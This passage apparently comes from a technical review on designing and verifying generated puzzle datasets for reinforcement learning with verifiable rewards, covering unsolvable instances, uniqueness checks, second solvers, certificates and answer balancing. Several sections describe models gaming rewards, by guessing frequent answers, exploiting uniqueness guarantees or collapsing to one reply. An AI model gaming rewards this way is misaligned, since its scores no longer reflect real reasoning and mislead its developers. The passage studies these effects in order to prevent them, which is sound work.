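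The first version of the study included puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve with three seats. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the study had counted these as failures by the models. The simulator could check every move correctly and still give a misleading result, because no sequence of moves could have passed.

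The puzzle is a version of one from about 800 AD, and mathematicians already knew when it could be solved. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, gives the smallest boat that works:

| Pairs | Seats needed |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 4 |

At most three pairs can cross with a two-seat boat, and at most five with a three-seat boat. With four or more seats, any number of pairs can cross.

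Efimova's proof finds every position that can be reached from the start. It first shows that only the numbers of people on each bank matter, not who they are, which greatly reduces the number of positions. For six pairs, only 38 positions obey the rules, counting which side the boat is on. With three seats, only 17 of them can be reached from the start, and none has everybody on the far bank, so the puzzle has no solution. A simple search program would reach the same conclusion almost instantly, so it would have been easy to check this before the experiment.

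Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle using only solvable combinations of 2 to 100 pairs and two to four seats, with ten attempts at each combination. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved 100 pairs with four seats. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, so difficulty did not simply increase with size.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the solution requires almost no planning, even though it takes 197 crossings. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is over. The actors never leave their agents, so no move can break the rules. The rerun also used a different model from those in the original study, so it cannot show how those models would have done on solvable versions.

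In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues similarly argue that with six or more pairs, the version with the larger, four-seat boat is so different that it is less suitable for testing planning. They dropped those puzzles from their revised paper but kept its conclusion, because most of the models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings.

The reply has merit because the failures on three pairs still count after the impossible puzzles are removed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the two-seat puzzles easily, so the early collapse may be specific to the models in the original study. The solvability condition is also easy to forget. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state it correctly, yet in their discussion they later describe puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats as having "a broader solution space".

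An instance can also be solvable but have a solution too long for the model to write. In the Tower of Hanoi, another of the four puzzles, the solver moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs, and n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move. At that rate, 12 disks need about 49,000 tokens and 13 need about 98,000, while the original study allowed 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks in response to this concern, but they note that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit. BeyondBench's generator estimates the answer's length in advance and shrinks any problem that would take more than 85% of the model's token limit.

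### Accepting every solution

Developers can keep an instance that has several solutions. BeyondBench stores the complete set and accepts any member of it. The list 2, 2, 5, 5, for example, has two modes, and a model that gives either one should get credit. The same applies to placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, where a verifier that stored only one arrangement would reject many correct answers.

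Listing every solution removes the false negatives that come from storing only one answer, as long as the list is complete. If the solver stops early, the solutions it missed become false negatives. The list can also get long, since there are 92 ways to place eight queens on an ordinary board and 14,200 ways to place twelve on a 12-by-12 board. For such tasks, it is simpler to check the rules directly. Listing the solutions also shows how many answers would pass, and therefore how easy the instance is to guess.

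### Unsolvable instances on purpose

Some designers want a model to recognise when a problem has no solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the UnsolvableQA dataset for this purpose. Its test set has 458 solvable problems and 441 unsolvable ones, which the model should label as unsolvable.

For the puzzles, programs confirm that no solution exists. In Game24, the player combines given numbers to make 24. The generator tries every calculation, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and keeps sets of numbers that cannot make 24. For mazes, it finds a junction that every route passes through, blocks it, and searches the maze to confirm that no route remains. The evidence that the mathematics problems are unsolvable is weaker, because a language model inserts a contradiction into a competition problem and a language model then checks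 it. The researchers also reviewed the test problems by hand.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 81% of the solvable Game24 problems but recognised only 17% of the unsolvable ones. Peng and colleagues then trained it on a mix of 637 solvable and unsolvable problems. Across the whole test set, its detection of unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. On the mathematics problems, detection reached only 40.4%. A smaller model also became much better at detecting unsolvable problems, but its accuracy on solvable ones rose only from 23.0% to 25.5%.

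Models did not learn to detect unsolvable problems unless the training data included some. The reward subtracted half a point when a model called a solvable problem unsolvable. Without unsolvable examples, this penalty led models to stop refusing altogether.

These results show that labelled unsolvable problems can change what a model learns. They don't measure the harm from unsolvable problems included by accident, where a model gets no reward for correctly reporting that there is no solution. None of the other studies in this section compares a model trained on checked puzzles with one trained on unchecked puzzles, so the case for filtering is based on the faults it finds and on what is known about false negatives and wasted groups.

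### Time limits and discarded instances

Finding a second solution can be hard even when the first is known. Computer scientists call this the another solution problem (ASP), and Yato and Seta proved in 2003 that it is ASP-complete for Sudoku generalised to grids of any size. A generator that already has one solution therefore has no known method of ruling out others that is fast on every large grid.

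As Williams notes, this result concerns what happens as grids grow and doesn't directly describe ordinary 9-by-9 puzzles, which are usually quick to solve and check. On 88 puzzles from the benchmark, a modern constraint solver called CP-SAT needed no more than about a tenth of a second per puzzle to find the solution, and slightly less to prove that it was unique. However, a generator that removes clues has to repeat the uniqueness check after every removal.

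How the programmer describes a puzzle to the solver can affect solving time more than the puzzle itself does. Williams compared two descriptions using the same solver. With the yes-or-no variables described above, the solver finished every puzzle within ten seconds. The second description stored each cell as a number and compared the cells in pairs. With a one-second limit, 2,576 of its 64,000 runs did not finish, but all of those finished when given up to five minutes. Among puzzles where the second description needed measurable search, proving uniqueness usually took more work than finding the solution, with a median ratio of 1.64.

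If a solver times out before finding a second solution, the puzzle may still have one. Code that treats "no second solution found" as "no second solution exists" is dangerous because it is most likely to wrongly accept the puzzles that are hardest for the solver. In a dataset like UnsolvableQA, the equivalent mistake would be to label a puzzle unsolvable because the first search timed out. Training would then reward a model for giving up on hard puzzles that have solutions.

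Discarding every puzzle that times out is safer, but it changes the distribution. In Williams's second version, all the searching was on puzzles with 30 or fewer printed digits, so a short time limit would have removed mostly sparse puzzles. A generator that accepts only puzzles solvable by simple forced steps has a similar bias. It would reject the 2,342 benchmark puzzles that have only one solution but need more than the two basic rules, as well as every puzzle in a separate sample of 64 hard ones.

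The puzzles lost to timeouts are not necessarily the ones a language model would find hard. Williams renamed the digits in some puzzles, such as by turning every 1 into a 5, which leaves the logic unchanged. For one puzzle, the work needed to prove uniqueness ranged from 0 to 15,563 solver steps, depending only on the names. A developer can recover many timed-out puzzles by trying a longer time limit or a different description. Counting the timeouts at each difficulty setting shows whether the remaining losses are concentrated in one part of the range.

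How a generator ensures a unique solution also affects the puzzles it produces. Bruun and Smart's program keeps a clue only if it rules something out, so informative types of clue become more common. Clues stating that two attributes belong to different people exclude just one link and are rare in most of their puzzles. Bruun and Smart found no clear relation between the types of clue and the accuracy of the model they tested, so this bias may have little effect on difficulty. They left out the two largest puzzle sizes they had considered because generating and evaluating those puzzles would have taken too many resources.

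### When uniqueness becomes a shortcut

A guarantee of uniqueness gives the model information that isn't in the clues. Experienced Sudoku players use it in a technique called the unique rectangle. For example, the four cells where rows 1 and 2 meet columns 1 and 4 might all be blank, with three that can only be 3 or 7 and a last one that can be 3, 7 or 9. If the last cell were also 3 or 7, the four cells would hold two 3s and two 7s, with matching digits in opposite corners. Swapping the 3s and 7s would then give another valid grid, because each row, column and box would still contain the same digits. The puzzle has only one solution, so the last cell must be 9.

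The player has found the digit without using the clues to rule out 3 and 7. The answer is correct for every puzzle that a sound generator produces, so a verifier that checks only the final grid will accept it. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the task. The technique is legitimate for published Sudokus, but it could fail on a timetable or a seating plan, which may have several solutions.

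A simpler version needs no special technique. In the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, a model that happens to try the third row first can stop there, because only one row can work. Xie and colleagues describe these puzzles as requiring strict deductive reasoning, but their answer check cannot detect whether the model considered the other three cases. Minimal puzzles give away a little more, because an unused clue means that the model has not finished. Red herrings remove that hint. With five of them, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on Bruun and Smart's largest published puzzles fell by 15 ± 7 percentage points, though the extra text could simply have been distracting.

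One remedy is to include instances with no solution, one solution and several solutions, and ask the model which kind each one is. The solver already provides the labels, and the model can no longer stop at the first arrangement that works. If the verifier tests constraints, the designer can instead mix in puzzles with several solutions and leave the question unchanged. A model that relies on the unique rectangle will sometimes write a 9 where no valid grid has one, and the verifier will reject the grid.

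## Checking the reference answer with a second solver

A generator can store the wrong answer even when an instance has exactly one solution. The usual defence is to compute the answer a second time and compare the results. This exposes an error only if the second computation doesn't make the same mistake, so the check is less reliable when the two computations have more in common.

### How a stored answer goes wrong

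Ordinary bugs, like the six-legged spiders in the earlier example, are one cause, and rounding is another. In Game24, the only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3). With floating-point arithmetic, a computer gets 23.99999999999999, so a generator that tests for exactly 24 would store "no solution". Peng and colleagues use exact fractions, which prevents this.

The stored answer can also be right for the generator's internal constraints but wrong for the problem as written. In *SATBench* (2025), a language model turns logical formulas into stories. One formula meant that if Dr. Brown has project 0, he also has project 1, but the model wrote that he has project 1 if he does *not* have project 0. *SATBench* reports 97% accuracy for this translation step, based on a manual check of 100 puzzles.

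A reference program may contain rules that aren't in the prompt. Programmers often add symmetry-breaking constraints, which speed up a solver by keeping only one of several equivalent solutions. If the answer is the number of solutions, the stored count will be too low. *CP-Agent* (2025) reports removing such constraints from 10 reference programs in CP-Bench, a set of constraint problems, and fixing logic errors in 9 others.

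### Four degrees of independence

| Second computation | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same seed | Results that change between runs | Every repeatable bug |
| Different algorithm, same constraints | Bugs in the solver | Missing or wrong constraints |
| Constraints written by another author | One author's mistakes | Faulty prompt text and misreadings that both authors share |
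| Solver that receives only the prompt | Prompts that don't match the stored answer | Misreadings built into both programs |

Suppose a maze generator allows diagonal moves internally, but its prompt permits only up, down, left and right. Rerunning the code gives the same path length, and so does running a different search algorithm that uses the same list of neighbouring cells. A second author who starts from the task description would probably implement the four-direction rule and get a longer path. A solver that works from the prompt would also get a different answer, and it would catch the opposite fault, where the code is right and the prompt is wrong.

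*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which studies whether models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, includes a check of the last kind. A program reads the English clues from the finished question without using the generator's data. Two different solvers then confirm that the clues have only one solution and that it matches the stored answer. All 12 pairs of logic questions passed. The check takes little work when prompts come from templates, because a simple program can parse them. But if the programmers of the generator and the checker both misread "next to" as "immediately to the right of", the answers will still match.

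### Known answers and disputed answers

A developer can also check the code against an answer someone else has worked out. For *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 86 puzzles from competitions, books and existing benchmarks. They rewrote each one by hand as a template whose names, numbers and conditions can vary, and saved the original values in a separate file. A validation script puts those values back into the template, solves the puzzle and compares the result with the known answer. They generated 1,000 variants of each puzzle and had 83,657 left after removing duplicates.

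This check catches a template that gets the original puzzle wrong, but it tests only one set of values. A template that mishandles ties will pass if the original has no ties. If the original has four answer choices, a faulty template could also match the known answer by luck. Checking each template against several puzzles with known answers, including some with extreme values, would make both problems less likely. Training on the puzzles improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on other benchmarks, but all the puzzles came from validated templates, so the gain isn't evidence that validation helped.

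Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, used disagreement to decide which answers to review. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems with answers and tried to solve the problems the others had written. If any solver's answer differed from the original, a separate call to GPT-5.4 reviewed the problem. The reviewer saw all the answers and the solvers' reasoning. It decided whether the problem had a unique, well-defined solution and, if so, which answer was correct. That answer became the new reference. The review removed 11 of the 570 problems.

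Reviewing only disputes saves work, but it misses a problem if every solver repeats the author's mistake. The reviewer can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues repeated the review of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the original reviewer on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. That leaves about ten disagreements, nearly as many as the 11 problems the original review excluded. The two reviewers also chose different answers to two problems. The researchers checked both by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. When they sampled more attempts, each model's most common answer was correct.

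### When both solvers make the same mistake

Suppose two solvers are each wrong on 1% of instances. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of instances, or 10 in 100,000. Now suppose half of each solver's errors come from faults they share. Both are then wrong on 0.5% of instances through shared faults, plus a negligible 0.0025% by coincidence. That leaves about 500 wrong answers in 100,000, so the second solver halves the error rate instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

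If both solvers happen to get the same question wrong, comparing their answers may still reveal the error, because the wrong answers can differ. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the comparison misses the error. A fault that both solvers share usually goes undetected in any answer format, because it usually produces the same wrong answer in both.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that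 of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and up to eight failed on the same one. If failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The programs came from two universities, but in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both. In one of these faults, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as 0.

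Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. One fault may affect two inputs and another several thousand, so the proportion of failures that were shared could differ from half. The 0.5% in the example above is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for a pair of puzzle solvers.

The result still holds when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents with models from several companies and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly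 the same inputs. A common bug was in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is enough when the points form an obtuse triangle.

Getting a second solver from a different model or in another language doesn't guarantee independence, but it can still help. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took a majority vote on each input, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

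### What audits have found

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) provides the most independent audit of generated datasets. GPT-3 translated each sentence of a problem into a formal fact, and a logic program then worked out the answer. The aim was to answer the questions, but disagreements with the stored answers also revealed 107 wrong instances among the first 1,000 in StepGame, which asks about the relative positions of objects, and 16 among 400 in one version of CLUTRR, which asks about family relationships. On bAbI, a set of 20 simpler tasks, only two answers disagreed, and both questions were ambiguous.

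In *AutoLogi* (2025), a language model writes puzzles together with the programs that verify them. A second program searches for an arrangement that satisfies the verifier. It found none for 23% of 139 puzzles in Chinese and 11% of those in English. Whether the fault was in the puzzle or the verifier, the instance would never have given a correct reward.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used several language models as the second solvers and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Among 600 questions from three logic tasks in the BIG-bench collection, they found nine badly written questions and no wrong labels. They describe their counts as lower bounds, because all the models might misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the person who wrote the answer.

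These rates range from zero to more than 10%, so a developer can't assume a typical figure for a new generator. The audits show that second solvers find faults, but none compared a model trained on the original data with one trained on the corrected data. The best evidence of harm is still Zhu and Kang's experiment with wrong reference answers.

### Certificates

For some answers, a solver can supply a certificate, which is extra information that lets a small program confirm the answer without relying on the solver. If the question is whether a set of rules can all hold at once, the certificate for "yes" is a satisfying assignment, which gives each variable a value so that every rule holds. The program checks each rule using those values.

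The certificate for "no" is a proof of unsatisfiability. Take four rules about a party:

1. Ana or Ben comes.
2. Ana comes or Ben doesn't.
3. Ana doesn't come or Cleo does.
4. Ana doesn't come or Cleo doesn't.

Rules 1 and 2 imply that Ana comes, whatever Ben does. Rules 3 and 4 imply that she doesn't, whatever Cleo does, so the rules contradict each other. Each step takes two rules with opposite claims about one person, removes those claims and combines what is left into a new rule. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows this pattern, so it can be far simpler than the solver that found the proof. For some families of puzzles, however, even the shortest proof of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. A certificate of uniqueness needs both a solution and a proof that no other exists.

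Other tasks have their own certificates. A 12-step route through a maze proves that the shortest route has at most 12 steps. To prove that no route is shorter, the solver can number the open cells so that the start is 0, the goal is 12 and neighbouring cells differ by at most 1. Each step then raises the number by at most 1, so no route can reach the goal in fewer than 12 steps.

Counts are harder to certify. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of packing exactly 50 widgets into boxes of 4 and 6, which is possible in four ways. Listing them proves that there are at least four but doesn't rule out a fifth. In the paper's dataset, a verifier checks the model's proposed solution when a task asks for one, but the reference answer to a yes-or-no or counting question is simply the solver's output.

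A certificate applies to the formal rules, not the English text, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee the right answer to the English problem. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that translated problems into logic and used a prover to revise earlier answers. The system changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could prove every hypothesis it tried. Of all the changes based on contradictory premises, whether right or wrong, 17 involved an "either … or" that the generator had meant as exactly one of the two but the translation had allowed to be both. Developers should therefore check that the premises can all be true together before accepting a proof.

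### Costs, disagreements and shared misreadings

Writing a second solver used to take a lot of work. Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of about 48 hours on each program, more than half of it on debugging. Coding agents have greatly reduced that work, although 21 of the 69 attempts by Ron and colleagues did not produce a program that passed the initial tests.

The second solver doesn't have to be fast, because it can run on a sample. If 300 random instances produce no disagreement, the developer can be 95% confident that the solvers disagree on less than 1% of instances, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 instances with no disagreement. The sample should include every difficulty setting, because some bugs affect only large instances. For small instances, a brute-force program is often the best second solver because it has little code to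 get wrong.

When the solvers disagree, the stored answer may still be correct. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined FOLIO, a dataset of human-written stories with a logical formula for each sentence. A solver run on the formulas disagreed with the stored label 18% of the time, largely because the formulas were wrong. Replacing every disputed label with the solver's answer would have added many errors. The researchers reviewed 275 instances by hand and corrected 17 labels.

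It is better to trace a few disagreements to their cause, fix the code and regenerate the data than to delete the disputed instances. One bug often causes hundreds of disagreements, and the disputed instances make good tests for the repaired program. Deleting them is quicker, but it leaves the bug in place and may remove most of one type of problem.

Two solvers can agree and both be wrong. *HyperLogic* (Ming Zhang, Qiyuan Peng and colleagues, 2026) had two AI agents from different companies independently translate long Chinese logic problems into code. A human expert then reviewed the translations with an AI assistant. When the agents' answers disagreed, one translation needed correcting in 81.1% of cases, and in another 9.5% the answers were the same but in different notation. When the answers agreed, both translations still needed correcting in 27.0% of cases, and the problem itself was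 ambiguous in 14.3%. The two agents used the same modelling library and instructions, which may have made shared mistakes more likely. These rates should be lower for template puzzles, which are much simpler.

The same team used two checks that don't depend on comparing answers. To find rules missing from the code, a checker takes concrete situations that the code allows and searches the text for a sentence that forbids them. To find invented rules, it removes one rule from the code and looks at the situations this newly allows. If the text permits one of them, the rule was too strict. In the maze example, the first check would turn up a route with a diagonal step, which the prompt clearly forbids.

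## Balancing the answers

Even when an instance is sound and its reference answer is correct, the answer can be easy to guess. If 70% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets an average reward of 0.7. Balancing means choosing instances so that guesses like this get as little reward as possible.

### Three levels of balance

A set is balanced overall if all possible answers are equally common. It is balanced within difficulty levels if the same holds at each setting of the generator's parameters. It is balanced given a visible feature, such as the length of the prompt, if the answers are equally common among prompts that share a value of that feature.

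A guesser who knows nothing about the prompt can do no better than give the most common answer every time. A guesser who knows a feature x can pick the most common answer for each value of x, and scores

Σ P(x) · max P(answer | x)

Suppose half of the instances are easy and 90% of their answers are "yes", while the other half are hard and 10% of their answers are "yes". Giving the same answer every time scores 50%, so the set looks balanced, but a model that says "yes" to easy instances and "no" to hard ones scores 90%.

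Graph questions can easily go wrong in this way. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) train models to say whether a random graph is connected, meaning that there is a path between any two points. They control difficulty with the number of points and the chance of an edge between any two. With 20 points and a 5% chance, a graph has 9.5 edges on average. A connected one needs at least 19, so the answer is almost always "no". With a 30% chance, it is "yes" about 98% of the time. An equal mix of the two settings would be balanced overall, but a model could answer nearly every question by counting edges. Wong and colleagues list logical consistency, a unique solution and controllable difficulty as design criteria, but not answer frequencies.

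*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a dataset of over 23 million logical statements to label as true or false. In one part, the task amounts to checking whether a variable appears in a list, and exactly half of the statements are true. But the models were trained on statements with short proofs and tested on statements with longer ones, and 64.6% of the training statements were true, compared with 38.7% of the test statements. This is probably because a search can stop when it finds the variable but has to check the whole list before concluding "false". In another part, which uses only "if … then" statements, 99.0% of the training statements were true, compared with 14.3% of the test statements.

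Balanced accuracy corrects for such differences when reporting results. It is the average of the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) notes that a constant answer therefore scores 50% even when one answer is rare. On the "if … then" statements, a model that wrote out a proof first scored 76.4%, while one that answered directly scored 34.8%. In balanced accuracy, the gap shrank from about 42 points to between 7 and 11. The correction doesn't change the reward a model receives during training, and it doesn't detect guesses based on features.

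For numerical answers, the baseline is the frequency of the most common number. The total of two dice has 11 possible values, but someone who always guesses 7 is right one time in six.

No set can be balanced on every feature, because the full prompt determines the answer. The realistic aim is to balance the features that are much easier to compute than the answer.

### How training settles on one reply

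Take a model that ignores the question and says "yes" with probability h. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so only groups that contain both replies have any effect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected push toward one reply in a group of n responses, for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation:

push toward "yes" = (n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for "yes" − average reward for "no")

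The last factor is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". When 70% of the answers are "yes", it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training moves the model toward always saying "yes". In a balanced set it averages zero, and neither guess has a higher average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

The push toward one reply weakens as the model settles on it. When h reaches 99%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both replies. At 100%, no group does, so the model keeps its average reward of 0.7 and stops learning. If the developer balances the set then, the average reward drops to 0.5 but the model still learns nothing. The developer therefore has to balance the set before the model settles, and it helps to track how often the model gives each reply as well as its average reward.

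### Choosing the answer first

A designer can also control the answer frequencies exactly, without discarding any samples, by choosing each answer first and building the problem around it, as the Sudoku generator does. But this method can leave traces of the answer in the problem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how much such differences matter in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem gives facts about Alice and rules such as "if Alice is smart and cautious, she is sad", and the task is to decide whether another statement follows. They used two generators, each able to produce every problem in the set. One drew facts and rules at random and then computed the answer. The other first marked every statement as true or false and then drew facts and rules consistent with those labels.

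Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on data from each generator. On new problems from the same generator, accuracy was at least 95.5% at every depth from zero to six steps of reasoning. But the model trained on rule-first data scored 57.3% on six-step problems from the answer-first generator, and the model trained on answer-first data scored 53.0% on two-step problems from the rule-first generator. Correct reasoning is the same for both generators, and the researchers proved that BERT is large enough to carry it out, so the models must have learned something else. A model trained on both kinds of data still scored only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly modified answer-first generator.

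For the graph task, an answer-first generator could make connected graphs by joining all the points in a random tree and adding more edges. It could make disconnected graphs by splitting the points into two groups and adding edges only within each group. Giving both kinds the same number of edges removes one clue. But if the two groups are always about equal in size, a model can learn to look for two large clumps and may then miss a graph in which a single point is cut off.

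Bottman and Oblomkov reduce such traces by making instances in pairs. They start with a problem in which the goal follows from the rules and change one item in one rule so that it no longer does. The two versions have the same length and the same number of facts and rules, so none of these features reveals the answer. Other clues can remain. In the small pair they print as an illustration, the changed rule makes the goal depend on something that no fact or rule supplies, which a solver can notice by looking one step back from the goal.

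### Rejecting and reweighting

Rejection sampling balances the answers without changing the generator. The program draws instances, computes their answers and discards the surplus of the more common answer. If 10% of draws are "yes", 10,000 balanced instances require 5,000 "yes" instances and therefore about 50,000 draws, of which the program discards about 40,000. N balanced instances need about N/(2p) draws, where p is the share of the rarer answer. If p is 1%, 10,000 balanced instances need about 500,000 draws, which take about 14 hours on one processor if solving each instance takes a tenth of a second.

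Balancing answers within a feature requires drawing more problems, because the rarest combination of answer and feature determines how many are needed. Zhang and colleagues balanced answers by the number of rules. Extra rules can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to be true more often. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Discarding surplus problems with the more common answer would have kept nearly all of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80, so the set would have lost most of its long problems. To keep the original mix of lengths and the same total, the researchers drew ten times as many problems, or 5.6 million. Even then, they balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data. Going up to 110 rules would have taken more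 than a hundred times the original number of draws.

On six-step problems from the answer-first generator, balancing raised BERT's accuracy from 57.3% to 68.1% with the same amount of training data. That is still far below the 99.0% of the model trained on answer-first problems, so BERT was using other features besides the number of rules.

The resources needed to balance features together grow quickly with the number of features. The table shows one combination from the same data. Average rule length counts each fact as a rule of length one.

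| Features held fixed | Share of "true" answers | Minimum draws, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, the same rule length, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is computationally infeasible, but their figures for the computation required apply to rejection sampling. Generating instances in pairs, where one is an edit of the other, matches several counts at once without discarding any instances, but only for features that the edit leaves unchanged. Removing every such feature is still infeasible, because nobody can list them all in advance.

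Reweighting keeps every instance and gives the rare answers more influence. If 10% of answers are "yes", each "yes" instance gets a weight of 5 and each "no" instance a weight of 0.56. The updates are noisier, since 10,000 instances weighted this way are equivalent to only about 3,600 balanced ones. In GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantages rather than the rewards. Multiplying the rewards for a prompt by 5 has no effect, because rewards of 5, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0 after division by the standard deviation.

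### Asking for more than yes or no

Even when yes-or-no questions are balanced, a model that guesses earns half the reward on average. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) splits the chance of success into two parts. If a model reasons its way to the answer with probability r and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, it succeeds with probability r + (1 − r)g. When r is 20%, a yes-or-no question gives a success rate of 60%, and only a third of the rewarded responses come from reasoning. The share that comes from reasoning rises to half with four options, and to 84% when the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 and all 21 numbers are equally likely.

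Guessing also makes it harder to set the difficulty. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 logic tasks, caps the difficulty at the hardest settings where a strong model solves a problem at least once in ten attempts. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time, however hard the problem was. The pipeline it describes checks solvability and difficulty but has no step to control answer frequencies.

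The remedy is to ask the model for a certificate, or witness, of its answer. For the graph task, a model that answers "connected" could list edges that join all the points, and one that answers "disconnected" could name a group of points that no edge leaves. There are 524,287 ways to split 20 points into two groups, so a lucky guess is unlikely unless many points are isolated. The checker has to reject the empty group and the group of all the points, since no edge leaves those either.

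Both answers should require a witness. Suppose only "yes" requires one, and the model's witnesses are valid 60% of the time. A correct "yes" is then rewarded 60% of the time, while a correct "no" is always rewarded. A model that can't yet tell the questions apart will drift toward "no", even though the two answers are equally common in the training set.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested both arrangements with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It had to say whether a goal followed from a set of rules and support its answer with a proof or a list of everything that did follow. When only valid evidence was rewarded, the model continued to recognise between 90% and 99.5% of the problems where the goal did not follow. In other runs, the model also received a reward b for claiming without proof that the goal followed, even when the claim was wrong. The outcome depended mainly on the ratio pr/b, where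 r is the reward for a valid list and p is the share of the model's lists that were valid before training. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. At a ratio of 0.8, the model recognised at most 3% of the problems where the goal did not follow by the end of training.

Richer answers also have a drawback, because the task then measures careful bookkeeping as well as the decision itself. Before this training, 23% to 34% of the lists were invalid, depending on problem depth, so the model would have received no reward for many correct verdicts.

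### Balanced and unbalanced training runs

No published experiment appears to have used RLVR to train a model on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same generated puzzle. The closest comparison is in document classification. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, with and without an equal quota for each answer in every batch. One task was to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted. The true rate was 22%, but the model trained without quotas predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Its macro-F1, a score that gives each answer equal weight, was 0.586, compared with 0.652 with quotas and 0.620 before reinforcement learning.

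On the other two datasets, balancing changed macro-F1 by less than 0.01, and on one of them the unbalanced run scored slightly higher. That dataset was the most imbalanced of the three, with only 11% of examples in its smallest class, but the model was already good at the task. Imbalance may therefore do the most harm when a model can't yet tell the answers apart, as the formula for the push suggests.

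The same experiments show that discarding groups whose responses all earn the same reward can unbalance the updates even when the prompts are balanced. If a generator's "no" problems are much easier than its "yes" problems, most "no" groups will be unanimous and be discarded. Zhou and colleagues therefore fill the quota for each answer after discarding these groups. The run that collapsed also discarded them, but drew its prompts without regard to the answer.

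Training on only one answer is the extreme case. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model on buggy programs alone, with a reward that on average favoured reporting a bug. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero. This was a single short run, but Peng and colleagues similarly found that models trained without unsolvable problems stopped calling anything unsolvable.

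The case for balancing the answers of generated puzzles under RLVR rests on arithmetic and analogy. The BERT experiments directly tested logic problems, but BERT learned from labelled answers and wrote out no reasoning. Models that write out their reasoning may rely less on answer frequencies. Tong and colleagues trained models on the "if … then" statements, 99% of which were true. The model that answered directly recognised only 27% of the false statements with longer proofs, while the model that wrote a proof before answering recognised 80% of those for which it reached an answer.

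## Testing instances with simple heuristic solvers

Balancing removes only the clues a designer has thought of. To look for others, a developer can write simple programs that lack the reasoning the task is supposed to require, run them on a large sample of instances and count how many they solve. If a program can determine whether a graph is connected without tracing any paths, a model may learn to do the same.

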